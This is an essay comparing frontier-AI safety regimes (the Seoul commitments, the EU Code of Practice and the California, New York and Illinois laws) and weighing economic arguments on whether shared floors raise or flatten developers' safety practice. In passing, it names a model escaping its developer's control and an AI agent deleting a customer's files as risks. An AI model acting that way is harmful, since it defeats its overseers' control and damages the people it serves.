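# Do shared minimum standards raise or flatten safety practice among AI developers?

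## What a shared floor with local implementation is, and which ones AI developers face

A federated minimum-standard regime sets one minimum requirement, or shared floor, for all its members and lets each choose how to meet it. The members may be companies, states or countries, and any of them may do more than the floor requires. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have had such a regime since May 2024, when sixteen AI companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish policies on severe risks. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since written versions of the same idea into law. People disagree about how these floors affect safety practice. They may raise standards at the companies that do least, or they may give the companies that do most a reason to settle at the minimum. Companies may also all adopt the same vocabulary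 but change little in practice.

The obvious alternatives to a shared floor are a uniform rule and no common rule. Under a uniform rule, a regulator would set the test, the worrying score and the safeguard for every developer. Outsiders could compare companies easily, but the regulator would have to know which test and safeguard are right and keep revising both as models change. With no common rule, each developer decides for itself whether to test for dangerous abilities. That was roughly the position in 2023. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, companies began publishing safety policies that September on their own initiative.

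A federated regime lies between the two, and its effects depend heavily on how much it fixes. Its shared floor could be "Publish a policy on biological weapons," which leaves almost everything open, or "Make sure that no untrained person can get working help with a pathogen from your model," which leaves open only the method. Both allow for practice above the floor, meaning safety work that a member does beyond the requirement. The ceiling is the highest level that members actually reach, though the word can also mean the most that the law lets a government require.

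### Governments above, companies below

The AI regimes have two layers. Governments share a floor, and companies write their own rules subject to it.

In the United States, state laws set the shared floor. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the third such state law and the first to require independent audits. No federal statute required the three states to agree, but *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls their laws "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a national standard in effect, because developers deploy their models in those states and everywhere else. *Divergence and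 Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) says the laws appear to be deliberately coordinated.

New York's RAISE Act gives some idea of how the state laws came to resemble one another. The governor signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment adopted California's revenue test for deciding which developers carry the heavier duties. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so that a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million and each later one at most $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta suggest a "lock-in effect", in which bills elsewhere moved quickly towards California's law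 once the state had settled on a mild one. The laws still differ, since New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and Illinois added the audit. The American floor is therefore only what the three statutes have in common, and any of the three legislatures can change its part.

A higher government can also pass a law that forbids lower governments from requiring less than a set amount (floor preemption) or more than that amount (ceiling preemption).

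The European Union's floor comes from a single source, the AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, turns these broad duties into specific commitments. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and prove in some other way that it does, an option that the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also notes. Meta refused to sign, as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*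 reported. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

In the lower layer, each company writes a safety framework, a published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. SB 53, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), joins the two layers by requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, the decision to release a model, outside assessment, cybersecurity for unreleased models and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The statute doesn't set a level for any of the ten, so the company picks the threshold and the safeguard. California can then penalise the company for failing to comply with its own framework.

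Each developer must therefore meet a common standard for what to write down and a standard it wrote itself. Two companies can both comply fully even if one has promised far more than the other.

### What a safety framework contains

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, and METR found nine elements that recur in them. The central one is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Two elements cover those safeguards, which are protecting the model's weights (the trained model's numerical parameters) against theft and controlling how people can use the model after release, for example by filtering its outputs. Two more set the conditions for halting a release and for halting development altogether. Frameworks also cover how hard testers should try to draw out a model's full abilities and how often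 they should test. The last two elements are oversight, inside or outside the company, and a procedure for updating the policy.

Not every framework had all nine. All twelve included deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy, but only eight set conditions for halting development and only seven addressed drawing out a model's full abilities. These counts record only whether a topic appears in the text, so a vague sentence counts the same as a precise one.

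The version of OpenAI's framework that METR excerpted has two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model crosses the "High" threshold if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI must then apply suitable security controls while it develops the model, and have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. A model crosses the "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the engineering or synthesis of a dangerous agent without human help once connected to the right equipment. At that level, OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

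OpenAI itself decides how to apply the words "meaningful" and "sufficiently", and much depends on how it does so. This is what local implementation means in practice. Another company could set its threshold at help to experts, or require a particular score on a test, and still have a framework with a threshold and a mitigation. California's ten topics don't even rule out a competitor-contingent clause, which allows or requires a developer to change its safeguards according to what rivals do.

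### The five regimes

The five regimes require companies to write similar documents, but they differ much more in the consequences for failing to write or follow them. The New York entries below follow the amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois entries follow the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU fine comes from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

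| Regime | Whom it covers | What they must write and publish | What the developer decides | Penalty | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | Companies that signed: 16 at first, 4 more later | A safety framework with risk assessment and mitigations | Thresholds, tests, safeguards, and when a risk is unacceptable | None | CSIS; METR |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter (July 2025) | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk": in general those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, plus models the AI Office designates | A "state-of-the-art" framework with measurable risk tiers; the public version may be a summary or have redactions | Where the tiers lie and which methods to use, within the state of the art; whether to sign at all | For breach of the AI Act: up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher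 | CSIS; METR; Wilson Sonsini |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty applies only to those with revenue above $500 million | A framework on ten topics; a transparency report with each new model | Thresholds, mitigations, and whether to use outside assessors | Up to $1 million per violation | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended March 2026) | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same ten topics "in detail"; a transparency report; a disclosure statement filed with the state every two years | As in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation | New York State Legislature |
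| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | As in California; the filing duty applies to large developers operating in Illinois | The same ten topics; a transparency report; a yearly disclosure statement; a yearly audit report with redactions | As in California, except that a compliance audit is compulsory | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation | Illinois General Assembly |

As of early December 2026, companies face enforceable duties in only two of these places. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Illinois framework and audit duties don't apply until 1 January 2028. All three laws allow some form of equivalence finding, in which an authority decides that one set of rules meets the requirements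 of another.

In the European Union, providers have had to meet their AI Act duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches for the first year. According to the Commission, its AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and holding technical talks with them about how to improve their practice. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines.

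The maximum fines differ widely. For any company with turnover above €500 million, the EU's limit is 3% of annual turnover. In California, a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold risks at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a single violation, and a larger company risks a smaller share.

Floors also differ in how much they require and how far they can be updated. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. California's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. That review can affect which developers the law covers, but it does not extend to their obligations.

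The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) ties the floor to the best available practice. Signatories accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. If the best developers improve, the others should in principle have to follow, but the standard could also fall if the best developers' practice gets worse. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that signatories' frameworks must also include criteria for accepting a risk and estimates of when models might pass the highest risk tiers.

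The Seoul commitments have no penalty, but they go further than the state laws in one respect, because signatories pledged to withhold a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. An early version of the RAISE Act would have made this a legal duty, but New York's legislators removed that provision. State law can still have the same effect indirectly if a developer's own framework includes a condition for halting release, because the developer is legally required to comply with its framework.

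### Where the regimes differ in scope

In a comparison for CSIS, Caroli and Mehta examined nine frameworks: six state bills (some never enacted), the EU Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from the AI developer Anthropic. All nine involve a safety framework, risk assessment, mitigation and publication. They differ first in whom and what these duties cover.

The training threshold is ten times lower in the EU than in the three states. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concludes from those figures that the state laws would reach only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too narrow, because the figures are outside estimates and the statutes also count the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's AI Office can also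 designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, which no American state can do. This matters for a cheap but capable model such as DeepSeek-R1, whose developer could fall below both American thresholds.

The state and EU rules also cover different risks. The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU rules also cover risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, and a single death can count as a serious incident.

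The EU's deadlines for reporting incidents run from two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. California allows fifteen days, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, but all three states shorten the limit to 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rules also differ in which risks a safety framework must cover. A framework that leaves out manipulation could satisfy California but not the EU, so two companies that both have safety frameworks may not have assessed the same dangers.

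### What "raise" and "flatten" mean

A floor raises safety practice if the lowest level among its members goes up, and flattens it if the highest level comes down and the gap between the two narrows. Both can happen at once, and the average level may not show it.

In an invented example, five developers have safety practices that score 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80 out of 100. After a shared floor takes effect, the scores are 40, 40, 45, 50 and 55. The table adds two other possible outcomes.

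| Outcome | Scores | Lowest | Highest | Spread | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the floor | 10, 20, 30, 60, 80 | 10 | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Raised and flattened | 40, 40, 45, 50, 55 | 40 | 55 | 15 | 46 |
| Raised only | 40, 40, 45, 60, 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 53 |
| Same words, same practice | 10, 20, 30, 60, 80 | 10 | 80 | 70 | 40 |

In the first outcome after the floor, the mean rises from 40 to 46 even though the two best developers got worse. The spread alone can also mislead, because it shrinks whether weak developers improve or strong ones decline. A finding that companies have become more alike is therefore not enough to show that safety practice improved. In the last row, no score has changed, though all five developers may have published new frameworks.

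Which measure matters depends on where the harm comes from. Suppose each score is the percentage chance that a developer's safeguards stop a serious attempt at misuse, and that all five models could do the damage. An attacker who can choose among them will pick the one with the weakest safeguards. The floor cuts that attacker's chance of success from 90% to 60%, and the decline at the top doesn't affect it.

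Now suppose that only one model is capable enough to cause the harm, and that it belongs to the developer who scored 80 and now scores 55. The same floor has more than doubled the chance of success, from 20% to 45%. If the model had belonged to the developer who scored 10, the floor would have helped. The danger in this case depends on the practice of the developer with the most capable model, which may not be the best in the industry.

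Anthropic's Mythos model partly illustrates the second case. In April 2026 the company restricted its release to selected organisations because the model could find software vulnerabilities. As CSIS observes, no authority could have compelled that decision, and another company might have decided otherwise. A capability that one developer has first can later appear in other companies' models, and the least careful company then matters more. A single score is also a simplification, since a company may guard its weights well but test poorly for biological risk. A floor could raise one of those practices and flatten the other.

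## The case that a shared floor raises safety practice

Supporters of a shared floor usually start from competition. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, who sponsored the act in New York's Assembly, describes how competition could wear safety down. In his example, Company A tests a model for six months, while Company B tests for three and launches first. Company A loses market share, so it cuts testing to three months for its next model, then to two, then to one.

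### The cost of being careful alone

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call responsible AI development a collective action problem. Every developer would prefer all of them to be careful, but each expects to do better by cutting safety work, given what it expects the others to do. The table below shows invented profits for two developers, A and B, with A's profit first. The penalty for cutting safety is 2.

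| What they do | No floor | Floor binds both | Floor binds only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A careful, B cuts | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts, B careful | 4, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Both cut | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Where they end up | Both cut | Both careful | A careful, B cuts |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to cut safety work. Without a shared floor, A earns more by cutting whatever B does (4 against 3 if B is careful, 2 against 1 if B cuts). B is in the same position, so both cut and earn 2, although both would earn 3 if they were careful. A large enough penalty for cutting, applied to both, makes being careful more profitable in each case, so neither has to pay it. If the floor binds only A, then A earns 1, which is worse than having no floor. This is why a careful developer might ask for regulation and insist that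 it cover rivals. Anthropic also uses collective-action reasoning in its safety policy.

The argument depends on speed being valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they are analysing pessimistic scenarios, in which whoever comes first gains at least a moderate advantage, and that later entrants do better in many markets. Drug companies also gain from speed, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the "bottom" in older industries.

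Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high. The evidence that falling behind had a similar effect was weaker, because that effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

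These results came from exploratory analysis after the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. One hypothesis predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but the two groups hardly differed. That is a problem for a floor that relies on penalties for carelessness, though it fits a floor that works by changing what rivals do. The experiment didn't include a floor, so it supports the explanation of the problem more than the claim that a floor would fix it.

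The payoff table also holds only if the floor fixes the practice in question and the penalty exceeds the gain from cutting it. The American state laws don't guarantee either condition. California's SB 53 doesn't set a minimum testing period, so Company A could cut its testing from six months to one without breaking the law, unless its own framework promised more. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so launching a few days early could be worth more than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

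A floor can also help companies that work together. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that makes a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Each company pays for all of its own safety work but receives only part of the revenue it brings in, so both do too little.

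In the simplest version of their model, revenue equals the final safety level, the two companies split it evenly, and each company's cost is the square of its contribution to safety. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875. If a regulator requires at least 0.3 from the maker and 0.6 for the final product, safety rises to 0.6 and each company earns 0.21, because each can rely on the other's contribution.

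The result depends on whom the floor binds. If a floor of 0.4 binds only the adapter, the maker can contribute nothing and leave all the safety work to the adapter. The maker's profit then rises to 0.2, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The state laws and the EU Code differ from this case because they put their main duties on the companies that train the models.

### Publication and broken promises

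If every developer has to publish a safety framework, outsiders can compare them and put pressure on the weakest. METR compared twelve frameworks and found that eight set conditions for halting development, so a journalist or a large customer could ask the developers of the other four why theirs don't. Askell and colleagues point out that without such information, buyers can't adjust what they will pay for a system according to its risk.

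Mandatory disclosure can improve safety only if the published text reveals what the company does and someone with influence over the company cares. In a statement endorsing SB 53, Anthropic (2025) said that the bill would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". It also asked for future rules to require more detail about tests and mitigations, so even a supporter of the law thought the required disclosures were not detailed enough.

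The other argument is that a legal floor makes safety promises harder to drop. A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks only its reputation, and that risk may look small when a competitor is about to launch. Bores says that AI companies have already failed to meet voluntary commitments. Anthropic warned that, without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Under that law, a company that breaks its own published framework risks a fine as well as damage to its reputation.

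This protects a promise only while the promise is in the framework, and a company can remove it by rewriting the framework. The company has to publish the change, so outsiders can see it, but the outcome again depends on whether anyone will press the company about it.

Anthropic also said that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already follow. If so, the law should add little work for those companies, and any improvement has to come from developers that do less.

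### One strict market can set the standard elsewhere

A floor may also affect companies outside the place that adopted it. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). In an interview broadcast by WQLN (2022), Vogel said that California is such a large market that companies would rather make everything to its standards than keep a separate product for the rest of the country. Companies that already meet a strict rule may then want other jurisdictions to adopt it. German carmakers asked the European Commission for stricter emission rules in the 1970s because they sold so many cars in California, according to the same programme.

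Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, set out five conditions that make this more likely for AI:

- The strict market is large, and international companies serve it.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- Its regulators have the expertise and power to enforce them.
- Customers won't leave if compliance makes the product dearer or worse.
- Keeping two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

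"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence", a paper on a draft of the EU's AI Act, argues that companies would probably apply some of the Act's requirements outside the EU, but not all. The cost of maintaining two versions seems to matter most for frontier models. A safeguard built in during training is hard to remove for one country, and the results of a dangerous-capability test are relevant wherever the company sells the model. But a developer can switch an output filter on in one country and off in another, and it sends incident reports only to authorities that ask for them.

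Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found evidence consistent with the theory in car exports from developing countries to countries with stricter emission standards. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined industry spending on pollution control in American states between 1977 and 1994, and found that California played at best a minor role. One possible reason for the difference is that emission standards for cars apply to imports, while limits on factory pollution apply only where the factory operates. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to a collection of essays on Vogel's idea, reports both movement towards stricter standards and continued differences between countries.

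An AI developer that trains one model and sells it worldwide looks more like the carmaker. But the California effect can spread only the stricter market's requirements. The three American states have nearly identical laws, so none has much extra strictness to spread. The EU has more, particularly its requirement to keep up with the state of the art.

### Why the leader might improve too

The payoff table gives a careful developer a reason to maintain its safety practice but not to improve it. In *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991), the economist Uri Ronnen uses a model to show that a minimum standard can lead a firm that already exceeds it to raise its quality further.

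Two firms sell products of different quality, with the leader's quality called H and the laggard's called L. Each firm first chooses its quality, q, and pays a fixed cost of q²/2. Then the firms set prices. Buyers' taste for quality, t, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A buyer gains t times a product's quality, minus its price, and buys one unit or none.

To solve the model, start with the prices. Buyers with the highest t choose the leader, those in the middle choose the laggard, and those at the bottom buy nothing. Once both firms have set their best prices, the leader's revenue is

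4H²(H − L)/(4H − L)²

and the laggard's is

HL(H − L)/(4H − L)².

Both firms' revenues depend on the quality gap, H − L. If the products were equally good, buyers would take the cheaper one, and price-cutting would drive both revenues to zero. The laggard therefore has reason to keep its quality low, both to save money and to avoid a price war.

Next come the qualities. Brécard (2009), in *On production costs in vertical differentiation models*, gives the result without a floor as H = 0.2533 and L = 0.0482. Now suppose a regulator sets a floor of 0.07. The leader is already far above it, and the laggard moves up to meet it. The leader's best reply comes from a condition that Liao (2008), in *A Note on Market Coverage in Vertical Differentiation Models with Fixed Costs*, derives from its profit, which here simplifies to

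4(4H² − 3HL + 2L²) = (4H − L)³.

With L = 0.07, H comes to about 0.257. The other figures in the table follow from the same model.

| | No floor | Floor of 0.07 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard's quality | 0.0482 | 0.0700 | +45% |
| Leader's quality | 0.2533 | 0.2572 | +1.6% |
| Gap | 0.2051 | 0.1872 | −9% |
| Laggard's price | 0.0102 | 0.0137 | +33% |
| Leader's price | 0.1077 | 0.1005 | −7% |
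| Share of buyers who buy | 78.7% | 80.5% | +1.8 points |
| Laggard's profit | 0.0015 | 0.0012 | −20% |
| Leader's profit | 0.0244 | 0.0208 | −15% |

The leader raises its quality a little to widen its lead over the laggard, because a closer rival forces it to charge less. This restores only part of the lost gap, since each further improvement costs more than the last. Buyers gain anyway, because the price per unit of quality falls by about 8% for both products.

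This matches the "raised only" case in the earlier example with five developers. But the leader has very little incentive to respond to the floor, because its profit would be only about 0.04% lower if it stayed at 0.2533. Almost any other consideration, such as a shortage of engineers, could outweigh that.

The leader's improvement also depends on the details of the model. Boccard and Wauthy (2010) note in *Ensuring Quality Provision through Capacity Regulation under Price Competition* that Ronnen's formal result holds only for floors near the level the laggard would have chosen anyway. In the example, a floor above about 0.096, roughly double that level, would make the laggard lose money and leave the market. The leader would then have no rival to differentiate itself from, and its most profitable quality would be 0.25, slightly lower than before the floor.

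Other economists have changed the assumptions and obtained different results:

- When costs rise with the number of units sold, Ecchia and Lambertini (1995), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Collusion*, find that both qualities still rise and the gap still narrows.
- When firms compete over how much to produce instead of over price, Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, finds that a mild standard reduces total welfare. Boccard and Wauthy add that the incentive to raise quality disappears.
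- When buyers also care about differences unrelated to quality, Garella (2003), in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, finds that the leader lowers its quality.

Garella's assumption seems closer to how the AI market works, since customers choose models for their style, price and skill at particular tasks as well as for safety. The laggard's improvement depends less on such assumptions, because an enforced floor forces any laggard that stays in business to improve.

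### Whether buyers see safety and pay for it

Ronnen's leader improves because buyers notice higher quality and will pay for it. Liao's version includes the explicit assumption that buyers have perfect information. Much of AI safety is hard for buyers to judge. Askell and colleagues compare it with aviation software, which passengers can't check for safety themselves. Buyers could wait to see which systems fail, but that is a poor method when a failure might be catastrophic. Developers may also misjudge the risk.

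Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the incentive to produce high quality*, studies firms whose customers can't see quality before they buy. Such a firm has a reason to keep quality high only if it earns a premium that it would lose by cheating on quality. Competition for customers can remove both the premium and the incentive it provides.

A floor may help here by changing how buyers see products, an effect that Ronnen's model leaves out. If buyers know that every product on the market meets a minimum, they have reason to think better of all of them. *Minimum Quality Standards and consumers’ information* (Garella and Petrakis, 2004) finds that this change in perception raises firms' return from improving quality. Buyers would have to believe that the regulator enforces the floor, though, and care about what it covers.

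The second condition is a problem because AI safety protects many people who are not customers. A business will notice if an AI agent deletes its files, and may pay for one that doesn't. It gains very little from a safeguard that stops a stranger from getting help with a pathogen. Ronnen cites safety products as a case where benefits to other people strengthen the argument for a standard. This is true of the floor's value, since each improvement is worth more to society than buyers pay for it, but benefits to strangers don't give the leader any revenue. If buyers paid nothing for a safeguard, both firms in the model would provide none of it without a floor and exactly the minimum with one.

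So the economic case is strongest for the laggard. There is also some reason to expect the leader to improve on safeguards that customers can see and want. But customers either can't see or don't want most safeguards against catastrophic misuse, so developers would need a motive other than sales to exceed the floor, such as fear of liability or the convictions of the people who run the company.

### Leaving it to the developers

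Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues that a "race to the top" isn't enough and that minimum practices must "lift up the floor". Anthropic has promoted the idea of such a race, in which one company shows that safety and commercial success can go together and its rivals feel pressure to follow. Competition can push companies to be safer on the whole, even without a legal floor, but it doesn't ensure that every relevant developer becomes safe enough. It can also be slow. Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, and Meta had also signed the Seoul commitments by then, so even that delay may understate how long rivalry alone would have taken.

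Developers could instead agree on a floor among themselves. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists possible joint measures, including testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, setting technical standards and pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Some of these are legally risky under American antitrust law, because an agreement to pause limits what competitors produce, and comparing test results may reveal commercial secrets. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from collaborating, even if they would win it. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

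The deterrent isn't complete, since members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an arrangement for sharing safety information in March 2025. The deterrent probably matters most for agreements with real commercial cost, such as a pause. Kranton notes that European industry associations have traditionally been able to set quality standards and punish members who fall short, while in the United States the power to regulate relations among firms is mostly reserved for government. A statute avoids this difficulty because companies can obey the same law without making agreements with one another. Felstead gives the EU AI Act's duties on evaluation, mitigation and reporting as an example.

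## The case that a shared floor becomes the ceiling

The collective-action argument assumes that a careful developer stays careful once the law binds its rivals, but that developer could relax instead, for any of six reasons. A low floor alone would not cause this, because the developer can stay far above it. The developer must also have a reason to lower its standards toward the floor.

### Legislators copy what companies already do

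A bill that mostly requires what large developers already do has fewer opponents. The findings at the start of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces them, describe publishing a safety framework as a best practice that the major developers had already established voluntarily. The legislature complained that some developers reported too little.

CSIS tracked more demanding proposals through the state legislatures up to June 2026 and found that the strictest failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. The clearest failure was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The senator who wrote it later wrote SB 53. The milder bills also lost provisions before they passed, and an analysis by the California Legislature lists several that were cut from SB 53.

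| Provision | Where it appeared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A way to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed the bill, and no newer state bill that CSIS examined includes it |
| Duties for companies that supply computing power | SB 1047 | The three state laws don't include them |
| Compulsory outside evaluation | Drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act | California and New York dropped it; Illinois kept it |
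| Whistleblower protection | A draft of the RAISE Act | New York dropped it; California kept it, but not for contractors |
| Maximum penalty of $10 million | A draft of SB 53 | California cut it to $1 million |

CSIS calls the most widely supported measures the "minimum common denominator" that stakeholders would accept. In its 2025 brief *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group ARI quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

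This is a small set of bills, and politicians can reject a strict bill for other reasons. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. That objection doesn't explain much, because SB 53 uses the same computing threshold. Illinois is a better counterexample, since it kept its audit requirement despite industry opposition that had defeated similar provisions elsewhere. The EU Code also requires outside evaluation, unless a model resembles one already considered safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

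A leader may also lower the floor by acting early. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, model a market with two firms and a regulator. If the better firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator writes the rule, the regulator chooses a weaker standard and social welfare falls. A likely reason is that a tighter standard would otherwise lead the better firm to raise its quality too, as in Ronnen's model, but a firm that has already committed won't change its quality. AI developers published safety frameworks before the laws, but they can rewrite them, so their commitment is weaker than the one in the model.

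Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that a law based on existing practice stops developers from quietly abandoning it. If legislators copy existing practice, leading developers should have to change little when a law takes effect. Anthropic describes much of its compliance document as an evolution of practices it has followed for years, which fits that prediction but shows only that the floor is low.

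### Compliance makes careful and careless firms look alike

Suppose a developer has 100 business customers and is considering extra safety work that costs $10 million a year. A customer who can recognise the work will pay an extra $200,000 a year for it. If only 20 customers can, the developer earns an extra $4 million and loses money on the work. If a trusted certificate lets all 100 recognise it, the developer earns an extra $20 million.

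A floor could weaken the incentive further by changing what the other 80 customers ask for. When they know that some developers do almost nothing on safety, they may want proof, and a careful developer can win them over with an outside test. Once every developer can say that it complies with California law, these customers may stop asking for proof.

*Certification and minimum quality standards when some consumers are uninformed* (Buehler and Schuett, 2014) compares a minimum standard with a certificate for passing a higher threshold. In its model, two firms pay fixed costs for quality, which only some buyers can see. Profits and social welfare would both rise if the firms could commit to higher quality.

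A minimum standard makes the two products more alike, which intensifies competition and may discourage a firm from entering the market. A certificate leaves each firm free to choose its quality, so the products can differ more and profits can be higher. When few buyers are informed, firms are willing to meet an ambitious certification standard, and the certificate then improves welfare more than a minimum standard does because it deters entry less.

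Buehler and Schuett's comparison supports adding a reward for high performers more than it supports removing the minimum. The American state laws have no such reward. SB 53 encourages developers to make disclosures "superior to" industry best practices but does not reward those that do.

SB 53 doesn't award a label for compliance either. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, so customers can learn more than whether a company passed. This mechanism should matter mainly for safety features that customers already wanted and paid extra for, because a compliance label can only remove a premium that exists. If the mechanism is at work, large customers will replace detailed safety questions with a request for proof of compliance, and developers with better-tested models will lose any price premium they had.

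### A settled floor removes the threat of a stricter one

Companies sometimes exceed the rules to discourage governments from writing stricter ones. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this for pollution in three steps:

1. Firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. Consumers see the result and decide whether to pay the cost of organising. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a requirement.
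3. Firms produce and sell their goods.

In a simplified example, consumers could spend $4 million on lobbying to win a total cut of 10 units, each worth $1 million to them, for a net gain of $6 million. If firms voluntarily cut 6 units, a campaign for the remaining 4 would only break even, so consumers would stay out of politics. Firms would avoid cutting the other 4 units and the cost of lobbying.

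Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea in a 1998 working paper on American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which were not then regulated. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States with more conservation-group members per head had lower releases per dollar of industrial output, even after the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution affected membership. Membership is only a proxy for the threat of regulation, and states with many conservationists may differ in other ways.

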